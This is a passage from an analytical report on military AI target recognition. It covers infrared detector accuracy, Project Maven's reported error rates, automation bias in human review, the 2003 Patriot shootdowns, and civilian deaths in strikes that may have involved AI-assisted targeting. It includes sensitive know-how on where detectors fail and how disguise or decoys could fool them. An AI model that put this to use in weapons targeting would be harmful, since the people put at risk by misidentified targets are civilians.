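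At 3 km, the software scored 62.2 percent on the tank and 16.3 percent on the pickup. It found about 44 percent of the pickups, and only 28 percent of the boxes it labelled "pickup" were correct. Safdar and colleagues suggest that it did better on the tank because the tank is larger and gives off more heat.

The small size of the vehicles in the image explains little of the overall drop. A vehicle at 3 km looks only a sixth smaller than at 2.5 km, and when the researchers trained and tested the software at 5 km, it scored 99.5 percent at night and 88.3 percent by day. So the 3 km images almost certainly contained enough detail to tell the four vehicles apart, but the software had not learned to use that detail at 3 km.

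The near-perfect scores may also overstate the software's accuracy. The videos run at 30 frames a second, so a test image could be almost identical to a training image taken a moment earlier. The training and test images also show the same vehicles in the same desert, so the software might score lower on images of a different pickup on a muddy road, even at a distance it was trained on.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, ran a broader test at TNO, a Dutch research institute. They trained a detector on three collections of infrared drone images and asked it only to find vehicles, not to tell their types. On other images from those collections it had an mAP of 63.3 percent. On a fourth collection with similar views it had 50.8 percent, and on a fifth, filmed from much lower, 25.6 percent. (These scores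 use the stricter rules for placing boxes, so they look worse beside YOLOatr's than they are.)

Drones filmed the fifth collection from 5 to 20 metres up, while most of the training images came from 80 metres or higher. The vehicles therefore looked larger, and a person would probably have found them easier to see, but the detector scored less than half as high as on familiar images. Domain shift caused only part of this drop. After the researchers added real infrared images from the fifth collection to the training set, the score rose to 52.3 percent, still below the 63.3 percent for familiar images. Some of the remaining gap may come from harder scenes or from having only about 1,000 training images from that collection.

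Darkness may have a larger effect than these figures show. Eker and colleagues discarded pairs of colour and infrared images that didn't line up. Most of the discarded pairs had dark colour images, so the test probably contained fewer night scenes than the original footage.

### Why scores drop, and what has raised them

Labelled infrared images are scarce, and military ones are often secret. Eker and colleagues combined three collections, but 95 percent of their roughly 24,700 training pairs came from one of them. A detector trained on such a set mostly learns how vehicles look in images from one group's cameras, taken at the heights that group flew. Three standard public collections for targets only a few pixels across, such as distant aircraft, contain fewer than 2,800 images in total.

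One remedy is to train the detector on synthetic data, meaning artificial images. Eker and colleagues used image-generating software to turn colour drone images from the two unfamiliar collections into infrared-style ones. The conversion can't be exact, because a colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine has been running. Adding the converted images to the training data still helped. So did adding grey versions of the colour images, which gave the detector examples of the new viewing angles and backgrounds. One conversion method moved some of the vehicles, so the boxes people had drawn around them no longer fitted, and the detector did worse than with no added images.

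The table compares the best of these results with the gains from real infrared images and from YOLOatr's redesign. All scores are mAP in percent, but the first row uses the looser rule for boxes.

| Change | Unfamiliar test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network design and training (Safdar and colleagues) | Four vehicles at 3 km | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| Synthetic and grey images added (Eker and colleagues) | Similar drone views | 50.8 | 62.4 |
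| Synthetic and grey images added | Much lower drone views | 25.6 | 41.6 |
| Real infrared images added | Similar drone views | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| Real infrared images added | Much lower drone views | 25.6 | 52.3 |

The artificial images produced about 70 percent of the improvement that real ones did in the easier test and 60 percent in the harder one. But the researchers already had labelled colour images from each new setting, which an armed force entering an unfamiliar region might first have to collect and label.

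Progress has been faster on the simpler task of finding a vehicle without naming its type. Safdar and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an older detector scored 96 percent at 4 to 4.5 km but only 3.5 percent at 5 km, an unfamiliar range. YOLOatr scored about 73 percent in the same kind of test. Another system in the 2021 study detected movement across several frames and did better, at 95 percent, but this method does not help find parked vehicles.

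Software may also rely on the background as much as on the target. A few warm pixels have no recognisable shape, so a detector has to judge them by how they differ from their surroundings. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyTBE* that a rule learned against one kind of background can fail against another. They trained detectors on two of the small-target collections and tested them on the third. In one of these tests, artificially varying the targets and backgrounds during training raised the overlap between the predicted and real target areas from 71 to 79 percent and cut false alarms from 31 to 13 pixels per million.

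*Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three collections. Averaged over the three tests, its changes to an existing detector raised the share of targets found from 87 to 90 percent and cut false alarms from 55 to 26 pixels per million. The lower rate still means about 1.7 wrong pixels per small test image. If a typical false target covered five pixels, there would be about one in every three images, or ten a second in ordinary video, although many of these would be the same object detected again.

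The size of the improvements in these studies is uncertain. Both teams tested an earlier detector, SCTransNet, on the same unfamiliar collection of images, but Fu and colleagues measured an overlap of 45 percent and Li and colleagues measured 59 percent. That 14-point gap is much larger than the 5 points by which Li and colleagues' new detector beat SCTransNet in their test. The teams may have split the images or trained SCTransNet differently. Until another group tests both new detectors under the same conditions, the ranking of the detectors is less reliable than the finding that unfamiliar images remain difficult.

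Weather and season alter thermal contrast, so they can change an infrared scene as much as moving to another place does. Cameras also differ in the noise they add, and *Ivan-ISTD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the artificial noise in many training sets is too uniform to resemble a real camera's. Opponents change the scene further when they cover vehicles, park them under trees or build decoys. They can change these methods, so a detector that copes with last year's disguises may fail on new ones. None of the scores above measures the effect of such deception, because nobody in those tests was trying to fool the software.

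### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, is the best-known military use of target-recognition software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how it works today. Image-recognition software searches live satellite or drone video and puts a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A separate language model summarised documents for the same system during the war with Iran.

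Accounts of Project Maven's first months conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong when American forces used it in Somalia.

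The two figures may describe different places or versions. Both could also be true of the same software if "accuracy" meant the share of objects found. For example, if 100 vehicles drove past and the software found 80 of them but also marked 90 other things as vehicles, its accuracy would be 80 percent, but 53 percent of its detections would be wrong.

The operators in Somalia soon stopped using the software. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that it judged each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything. The operators tried it again after a Maven specialist came to help. During one live operation, it marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human viewer had noticed, but one success doesn't show how often the software found people whom analysts missed.

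The best-known figures date from 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in tests Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training images emphasised deserts, and Maven did worse elsewhere. Bloomberg, which published the figures, put its success rate in bad conditions below 30 percent. If the 60 and 84 percent rates are shares of real objects identified, Maven missed about 40 in every 100 and the analysts missed 16. The figures don't include the number of false alarms, so we can't use them to calculate what share of alerts was right.

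The software's desert training had already caused problems in Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that after Russia's invasion in February 2022, American staff found the software wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. They collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the software overnight, and it began to find Russian tanks. Tanks with their turrets blown off also caused trouble, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book. A single algorithm could need 10,000 labelled images. The military reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

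Retraining can fix a weakness in the software quickly if someone notices it and suitable images exist. A column of tanks on a road outside Kyiv provides many images of the same kind of target, but a rare launcher that its crew keeps under cover may provide very few. Users may also not notice that the software is missing the launcher.

Public figures newer than those from 2024 are hard to find. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by NGA, the US agency that analyses satellite images, lists among Maven's successes improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no error rates or test conditions. The claim is plausible for some objects in some conditions, because developers keep retraining the software and the 2024 figures may be out of date. It is still no substitute for a published test in snow, in cities and on objects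 that resemble targets.

The same agency began an accreditation pilot for such models in September 2024. NGA (2024) said it would assess how developers build and test a model, and how robust their methods are. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* later reported that the agency had accredited two models, one of them in Maven. Accreditation may well catch poor testing, but an outsider still needs the test results to judge whether a particular alert is likely to be right.

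Recognition on board a drone has been harder. Manson said in March 2026 that it had not been successful on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing, although adapted Maven software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. This was partly because of late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone. Sea spray on the lens could also make the software lose track of a ship. Officials told her that they would accept more risk at sea, where a miss would probably hit water, than in a city. But even at sea, the weapon may hit a merchant ship if the software mistakes it for a destroyer.

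### Why a vehicle test can't identify a church

The detector that Eker and colleagues tested had one label, "vehicle", which would have been correct for a rocket launcher, a truck full of irrigation pipe or a priest's car. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether it could tell them apart. YOLOatr's four labels separate a tank from a pickup, but not a fighter's pickup from a farmer's. Neither test included classifying buildings.

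Software can learn to recognise kinds of building, as the early Maven trials showed. With enough labelled images, a detector might pick out the towers, crosses and long nave roofs of churches. Researchers would have to test it on barns, plain churches without towers and churches of other traditions, using images from regions absent from its training data. A high score would show that it could recognise churches by their appearance.

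Labelling a building's use is different, because the person who draws the box often can't see the use in the image either. A detector that labelled the school in Minab "building" would have been correct. But if people had labelled it "naval building" from its outdated target file, a network trained on that label could have learned their mistake, and a test based on the same file would have counted it as correct.

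A useful test would need independent confirmation of how each building was used on a given date, and would include schools in former barracks and congregations in old warehouses. The software would probably need maps and records as well as images. Testers would also have to count how often it labelled a protected site as military, because an overall score can hide that error. In a city with 10,000 buildings and 10 real military targets, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would produce about 200 false alerts. If 500 of the buildings were churches, schools and hospitals, and the software misidentified them at the same rate, about 10 of those alerts would be on protected sites.

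## What happens when people check targets proposed by software

Human reviewers can prevent harm from false alerts by target recognition software if they notice and reject them before an attack. Experiments, mostly with civilian volunteers, have measured how often reviewers notice these errors. There is less evidence from real strikes, because armed forces seldom reveal which targets software proposed. The best-documented cases are from 2003, when American air defence crews shot down two aircraft that their computers had mistaken for missiles.

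### How much a reviewer can add

In the earlier example, software that examined 1,000 objects around the village raised an average of 9.5 true alerts and 19.8 false ones, so 32 percent of its alerts were correct. Suppose a reviewer approves 95 percent of the true alerts and rejects 80 percent of the false ones. The reviewer then approves about 9 true alerts and 4 false ones, so about 70 percent of the approvals are correct.

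A reviewer who sees only the picture that the software analysed will probably do worse. Irrigation pipe that the software misclassifies as rocket tubes may look like rocket tubes to a person too. If this reviewer rejects only 30 percent of the false alerts, the share of approvals that are correct rises to just 39 percent.

The effect of any reviewer follows from one ratio:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of true alerts approved / share of false alerts approved)

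The ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, for the better reviewer and 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, for the one who has only the software's picture. A reviewer who approves every alert, or who rejects half of them at random, has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing.

| Review | True alerts approved | False alerts approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Rejects 30% of false alerts | 9.0 | 13.9 | 39% |
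| Doubts 80% of false alerts but rejects only half of those | 9.0 | 11.9 | 43% |
| Rejects 80% of false alerts | 9.0 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Two independent reviewers who each reject 80% | 8.6 | 0.8 | 92% |

The third row describes a reviewer who spots as many errors as the better reviewer but doesn't feel free to act on all of them, perhaps because a commander wants more targets. This removes most of the benefit of the reviewer's skill.

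Reviewers need time to get new information. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, moving a drone to see the truck from the side or calling someone who knows the village, 29 alerts take nearly five hours. At 20 seconds each, they take about ten minutes, but the reviewer can do little more than look at the same picture again. The value of review therefore depends on whether the reviewer has independent information, enough time to use it and the freedom to refuse.

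Even with good review, most approvals can be wrong when real targets are very rare. If only one of the 1,000 objects were a real target, about four in five approvals would still be wrong for the reviewer who rejects 80 percent of false alerts. A reviewer who looks only at alerts also can't find a launcher that the software missed.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to approve a false alert, or to overlook something because the software raised no alert. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

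*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets tried to identify aircraft in a simulated military task, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public, similar in age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier study. The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely matched how much trust its advice deserved.

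This is some evidence that military education helps, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it caused the difference. The public sample came from nine countries, so nationality could explain part of it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The survey also took only about 12 minutes, and a cadet who weighs advice sensibly in a survey may do so less well as an officer at the end of a night shift, with a commander waiting.

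People can also trust a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a non-military experiment, participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. When they were right and the AI was wrong, participants with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 32.3 percent of the time, while those without such experience did so 40.2 percent of the time.

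Written explanations worked best for the experienced participants, but even then, these participants switched only 51.1 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They also switched 36.9 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, about the same ratio as the weaker reviewer in the village, though the comparison is loose because the experiment's figures cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. With one other combination of participants and explanations, people followed good advice 76.7 percent of the time and bad advice 73.3 percent, so whether they switched had almost no relation to whether the AI was right.

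Experts seem less prone to automation bias on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task that fitted their own work, and where studies did find bias under those conditions, the evidence was much weaker. An analyst who reviews targets for a living is more like these experts than the online workers are, but one with hundreds of alerts to clear may also have a reason to finish quickly.

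*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the earlier study that supplied the public sample for West Point, tested 9,000 adults. Those who got every practice question wrong later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. The most skilled people switched about 20 percent of the time when the researchers' description of the AI inspired high confidence and 16 percent when it inspired low confidence. The least skilled switched at about the same rate whatever the description, so a warning about the software's limits may have the least effect on the people who most need it. Switching isn't always a mistake, since someone who keeps getting the answer wrong has good reason to accept help.

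More accurate software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer on a test range where 98 percent of alerts are right gets little practice at spotting false ones, and may then move to a farming district where most alerts are false.

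Training people simply to distrust the machine would be a poor solution. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner as a case of too little trust, because the ship's crew rejected correct information from their combat system.

### Two aircraft that a computer classified as missiles

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot air defence battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks, and it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them on their screen. They sent a friend-or-foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

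The crew had about one minute to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, lists many causes that began well before then. The computer had been programmed with very broad criteria, meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them. According to the inquiry, the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

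The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply in its classification, so seeing that there was no reply gave the battery's crew no independent confirmation. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, though a complete power failure would have stopped the Tornado from sending that signal too.

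Better evidence existed elsewhere, but the crew couldn't easily get it because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Waiting might also have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed,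 but concluded that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from this mistake.

Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) recounts that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a coordination centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. The centre ordered the launch of two Patriot missiles.

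The investigation found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking the same hostile missile. They were tracking the same object, but the two batteries used the same kind of radar and computer, so the second report was weak evidence that the first had identified it correctly. A pilot's voice on the radio or a list of returning aircraft would have been a better check.

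Central Command disciplined nobody over the F/A-18. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* records that White's widow sued Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer, in 2007. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff, and that pilots get a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would let people discover the fault before a missile crew has only a minute to decide whether to fire.

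### Maven in Somalia and Syria

The public record is much less detailed for newer software. Shabibi (2026) examined civilian harm in Somalia before and after the Pentagon introduced Project Maven's recognition software there in December 2017. The November 2026 analysis for Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years on either side of that date. The Intercept published a version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

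Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 deaths reflect more deaths per strike. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is also uncertain, because it is based on only about 9 strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

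Other changes could explain both increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. Researchers could begin to separate these causes by comparing strikes made between the rule change and Maven's arrival with later ones, but the first group would be small.

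It is also unclear how many of the later strikes used the software, because the Pentagon rarely says and the first operators in Somalia stopped using it for a time. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But one can't conclude from the same data that it increased harm, and Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. The number of strikes would be expected to rise if software helped analysts find targets faster or if the rules were loosened.

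The casualty figures are disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than ten years of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Palantir, which took over work on Maven after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

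A correct alert can contribute to a mistake, as one did in Syria in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

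A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that civilians had been harmed, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle. Somebody then had to judge quickly, while a raid was under way nearby, whether the people in it were a threat, and the software's detection gave the commander little help with that.

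### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped locate possible threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His family said he was standing a few metres away from the car. The US military accepted that it had killed one civilian in that night's strikes and sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025.

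Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified al-Rawi as that civilian and asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. An investigation can't rule out the use of AI if nobody recorded whether it was used, so the second answer greatly weakens the first.

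Even proof that Maven had proposed the car as a target wouldn't show that Maven caused the death. If the car was a lawful target, the software may have been right, and the failure was that nobody saw a man standing nearby. If the car was the wrong target, investigators would need to know what the software had flagged, what else the reviewer had seen and how long the review had taken. Airwars has examined hundreds of American civilian casualty assessments and found none in which investigators had looked into the technology used to select the target. Without records of what the software flagged and how people reviewed it, a force can't learn whether its reviewers catch the software's errors.

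### Lavender and the time to check a target

The best-known claim about rushed review concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify people with apparent links to Hamas. Airwars reports that it had at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

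The Israeli military disputed this account when it became public in April 2024. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify terrorists, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, also think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They interpret Lavender's use as a reflection of how much certainty human commanders were willing to accept.

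These accounts can't all fully describe the same practice, but each may be partly true if a rule requires careful checks and some officers skip them. Outsiders would need the review logs to know how common 20-second checks were. The commanders' standard of certainty matters whether or not the checks were careful. A careful analyst who applies a low standard will approve many wrong targets even without automation bias.

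The number of names alone did not make quick reviews necessary. One person spending 20 seconds on each could go through all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or about 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. Ten minutes may not be enough, because a target's phone may have changed hands or two people may share a name, and checking that could take days.

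American commanders also value the speed of targeting software. A former head of NGA, the agency that runs Maven's recognition software, said the software could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting team of about 20 people. If a team of that size split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. They would have longer if the software dismissed most candidates by itself, but then nobody would check those dismissals.

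Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is reasonable, because when software doubles the number of proposed targets, a force has to add reviewers, let targets wait or halve the time for each review. Waiting is harmful when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire, but usually not when it is a building that has been on a list for ten years.

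### Using software to check people

Software can also detect signs that an attack should not go ahead. Lewis and Ilachinski propose comparing the images used for a collateral damage estimate with newer ones, to find changes that a busy analyst may miss, such as extra cars beside a building. This comparison might have flagged the new fence and gate at the school in Minab. Lewis and Ilachinski also propose alerts for when people enter the area around a target and for when a crew is no longer following the vehicle they started with. In Kabul in 2021, an alert for new arrivals might have detected the child who was visible two minutes before launch.

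A program could also search for red crosses and other protective symbols, which Australian forces have tested in field experiments. The symbol would have to be visible to the camera, and painted crosses don't show up in most thermal images. Lewis and Ilachinski add that a symbol doesn't prove a site is protected, because the site may have lost its protection or someone may be misusing the symbol. A warning from the program would still give a person a reason to look again.

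Frequent false alarms matter less for this kind of software because each one only leads to an extra review. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes and 10 of the targets are wrong. A program flags 8 of the 10, but also 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50 correct targets. Only about one flag in seven is right, which would be a terrible rate for a program that proposed attacks. But if each review takes an hour, analysts can recheck the 58 flagged targets in 58 hours instead of spending 1,000 hours on the full list, and they have a chance to stop eight mistaken attacks.

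The program would still miss two wrong targets, and automation bias could make those harder to catch. A reviewer who sees no warning may assume the software has cleared the target, when it has only failed to find a problem. Forces would therefore have to keep checking some unflagged targets by hand, which would also show how many errors the program misses.

People can also ignore correct warnings, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A force could require a named person to answer each warning in writing before the attack goes ahead. This requirement would slow some strikes on real targets, and commanders would need a way to override it when troops are under fire. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw little sign that armed forces were seeking tools specifically to protect civilians.

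## What a weapon would have to get right without a person's approval

If nobody approves an attack, software has to make the checks that planners, commanders and crews now share. The failures and near misses on record suggest seven of them:

| What the software would have to do | Case that shows why |
|---|---|
| Withhold an attack when the image is ambiguous | The hot object on the coast of Montenegro |
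| Treat an unfamiliar object as unfamiliar | The US Air Force test in which software was 90% confident and 25% right |
| Detect that a building's use has changed | The barn near Viti |
| Hold current data on protected sites and count old data as doubt | The school in Minab |
| Detect people who arrive after launch | The civilians near Mosul |
| Confirm that the lock is still on the same object | The Maverick missile at Observation Post 4 |
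| Stop when the weapon loses its link or its position | The gunship at Kunduz |

In Montenegro and near Mosul, people made the right decision. Engineers have made progress on some of these checks, but others need information that no sensor on a weapon can collect.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar objects

A crew that can't tell what it is looking at can fly closer, ask another aircraft to look or go home. Software can abstain, which means that it answers "not sure" and the weapon doesn't attack. Somebody has to decide in advance how much certainty is enough. Suppose that attacking a farmer's truck is c times as bad as letting a launcher escape, and that p is the probability that the object is a launcher. Attacking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and holding fire has an expected cost of p. Attacking is the better choice only if

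p > c / (1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p has to exceed 50 percent. If killing the farmer is 99 times as bad as the other mistake, p has to exceed 99 percent. The law gives no value for c. Captain Stuewe, the pilot in Montenegro, could make the judgment for one hot object and one radar, which he could come back for. But the people who set a weapon's threshold have to choose a value of c that will apply to every truck the weapon may meet.

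The rule also fails if p is wrong. In the earlier example, when launchers were rare, a score of 0.95 meant only about a 16 percent chance that the target was a launcher. A weapon that attacked at that score would mostly attack farmers, even though its rule appeared strict.

The older way to handle unfamiliar objects is to give the weapon a list of permitted targets. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington research centre CNAS, describes American weapons that compare what they detect with such a list and don't attack without a match. A combine harvester probably wouldn't match, so the weapon wouldn't attack it. Newer software can also measure how much an image differs from its training images, or run several networks and abstain when they disagree.

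These methods work best on objects that look strange, but a truck loaded with irrigation pipe looks like a launcher, and several networks trained on the same images may all mistake it for one. A second kind of sensor helps only if it can tell the two objects apart. Radar, for example, might distinguish a launcher's steel tubes from plastic pipe, but not from steel pipe.

Abstention can also make a weapon useless. The first snow of winter may make every real launcher look unfamiliar, so the weapon attacks nothing. That is safe, but a commander who needs the launchers destroyed will want the weapon to abstain less often.

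### Buildings and old data

Crews usually learn what a building is used for from people who have watched the place or know somebody there, and rarely from looking at it. Software must compare new images with old ones before launch, because a weapon diving towards a roof has one view and a few seconds. Some changes leave no outward sign, as when the barn near Viti changed hands.

The most reliable safeguard may be to stop the weapon from selecting buildings as targets. A tank is nearly always military, but a barn's status can change overnight depending on who sleeps there. With this limit, a person would have to approve every attack on a building.

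Target labels need an expiry date because buildings change use. If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list did so each year (an invented rate), about 87 percent of the labels (0.98⁷) would still be right after seven years, leaving about 130 wrong on a list of 1,000. A weapon could be built to reject any target whose entry nobody had confirmed within a set time, which might be only minutes for a vehicle.

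An expiry date would have helped at Minab only if extending it required new evidence. Commanders there reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence, and hurried staff could just as easily renew a thousand dates without checking them. An expiry date also doesn't help with a site that isn't on any list, such as a warehouse where displaced families took shelter yesterday. Software could treat every unlisted building as possibly protected, but then the weapon could attack almost no buildings.

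### People who arrive late, and locks that slip

Near Mosul, a crew member saw one person and called off the strike. Software might react faster, but only if the person is visible and large enough in the image to detect. With the example camera used earlier, someone 1.7 metres tall is about 3 pixels high at 5 km and 17 pixels high at 1 km. A weapon flying at 250 metres per second covers the last kilometre in four seconds, so it has little time to turn away when it can see people best. A drone circling nearby could watch for longer and, with a working link, send an abort signal. Neither the weapon nor the drone would see people indoors.

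Engineers would also have to decide what the weapon does when it detects someone. The simplest rule is to abort if anyone nearby might be a civilian. The law is less strict, because it requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which no sensor measures. Destroying a launcher is worth more if it is about to fire on a town than if it has no rockets left. The strict rule avoids this comparison, but it gives an enemy a reason to park launchers among civilians.

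If no operator is watching during the flight, the software has to identify the object again as the weapon approaches to catch a slipped lock. The picture gets sharper, so a late check could catch a lock that has moved from the truck to a tractor. It would be much less useful if the lock had moved to another truck of the same type. Software can also do worse at close range if its training images were taken from far away, as the detector tested at TNO did when vehicles looked larger than usual.

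If a check fails after release, the weapon has to come down somewhere harmless. A crew can pick an empty field before release, but a weapon that searches for its own targets would need a safe place near each target. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether a place such as a car park is acceptable.

### Lost links, and limits on area and time

The Kunduz crew still attacked after losing their data connection and some of their targeting accuracy. Designers can make a weapon stop automatically in those conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get more input from an operator.

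A common reason for wanting autonomy is that the weapon may lose its link to its operator. If the weapon stops whenever the link fails, an opponent can stop it by jamming, but if it continues, nobody can call it back when a family walks into view. Restricting the weapon to a permitted area is also imperfect, because the weapon may misjudge its own position. If its position estimate is off by 300 metres, it can attack a building outside the area while its map shows the building inside. Comparing position estimates from two independent navigation methods would reveal some of these errors.

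In the 1990s, after the Gulf War, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to find missile launchers that hid, fired and moved. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its target library. CNAS reports that it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially when it searched for longer or over a wider area. A data link could have let an operator check its targets, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

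Their worry is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Sixty-two square miles is about 160 square kilometres. With five civilian trucks in each square kilometre, the weapon could meet 800 of them. If its software mistook one truck in 1,000 for a launcher, the chance of at least one false match among all 800 would be

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

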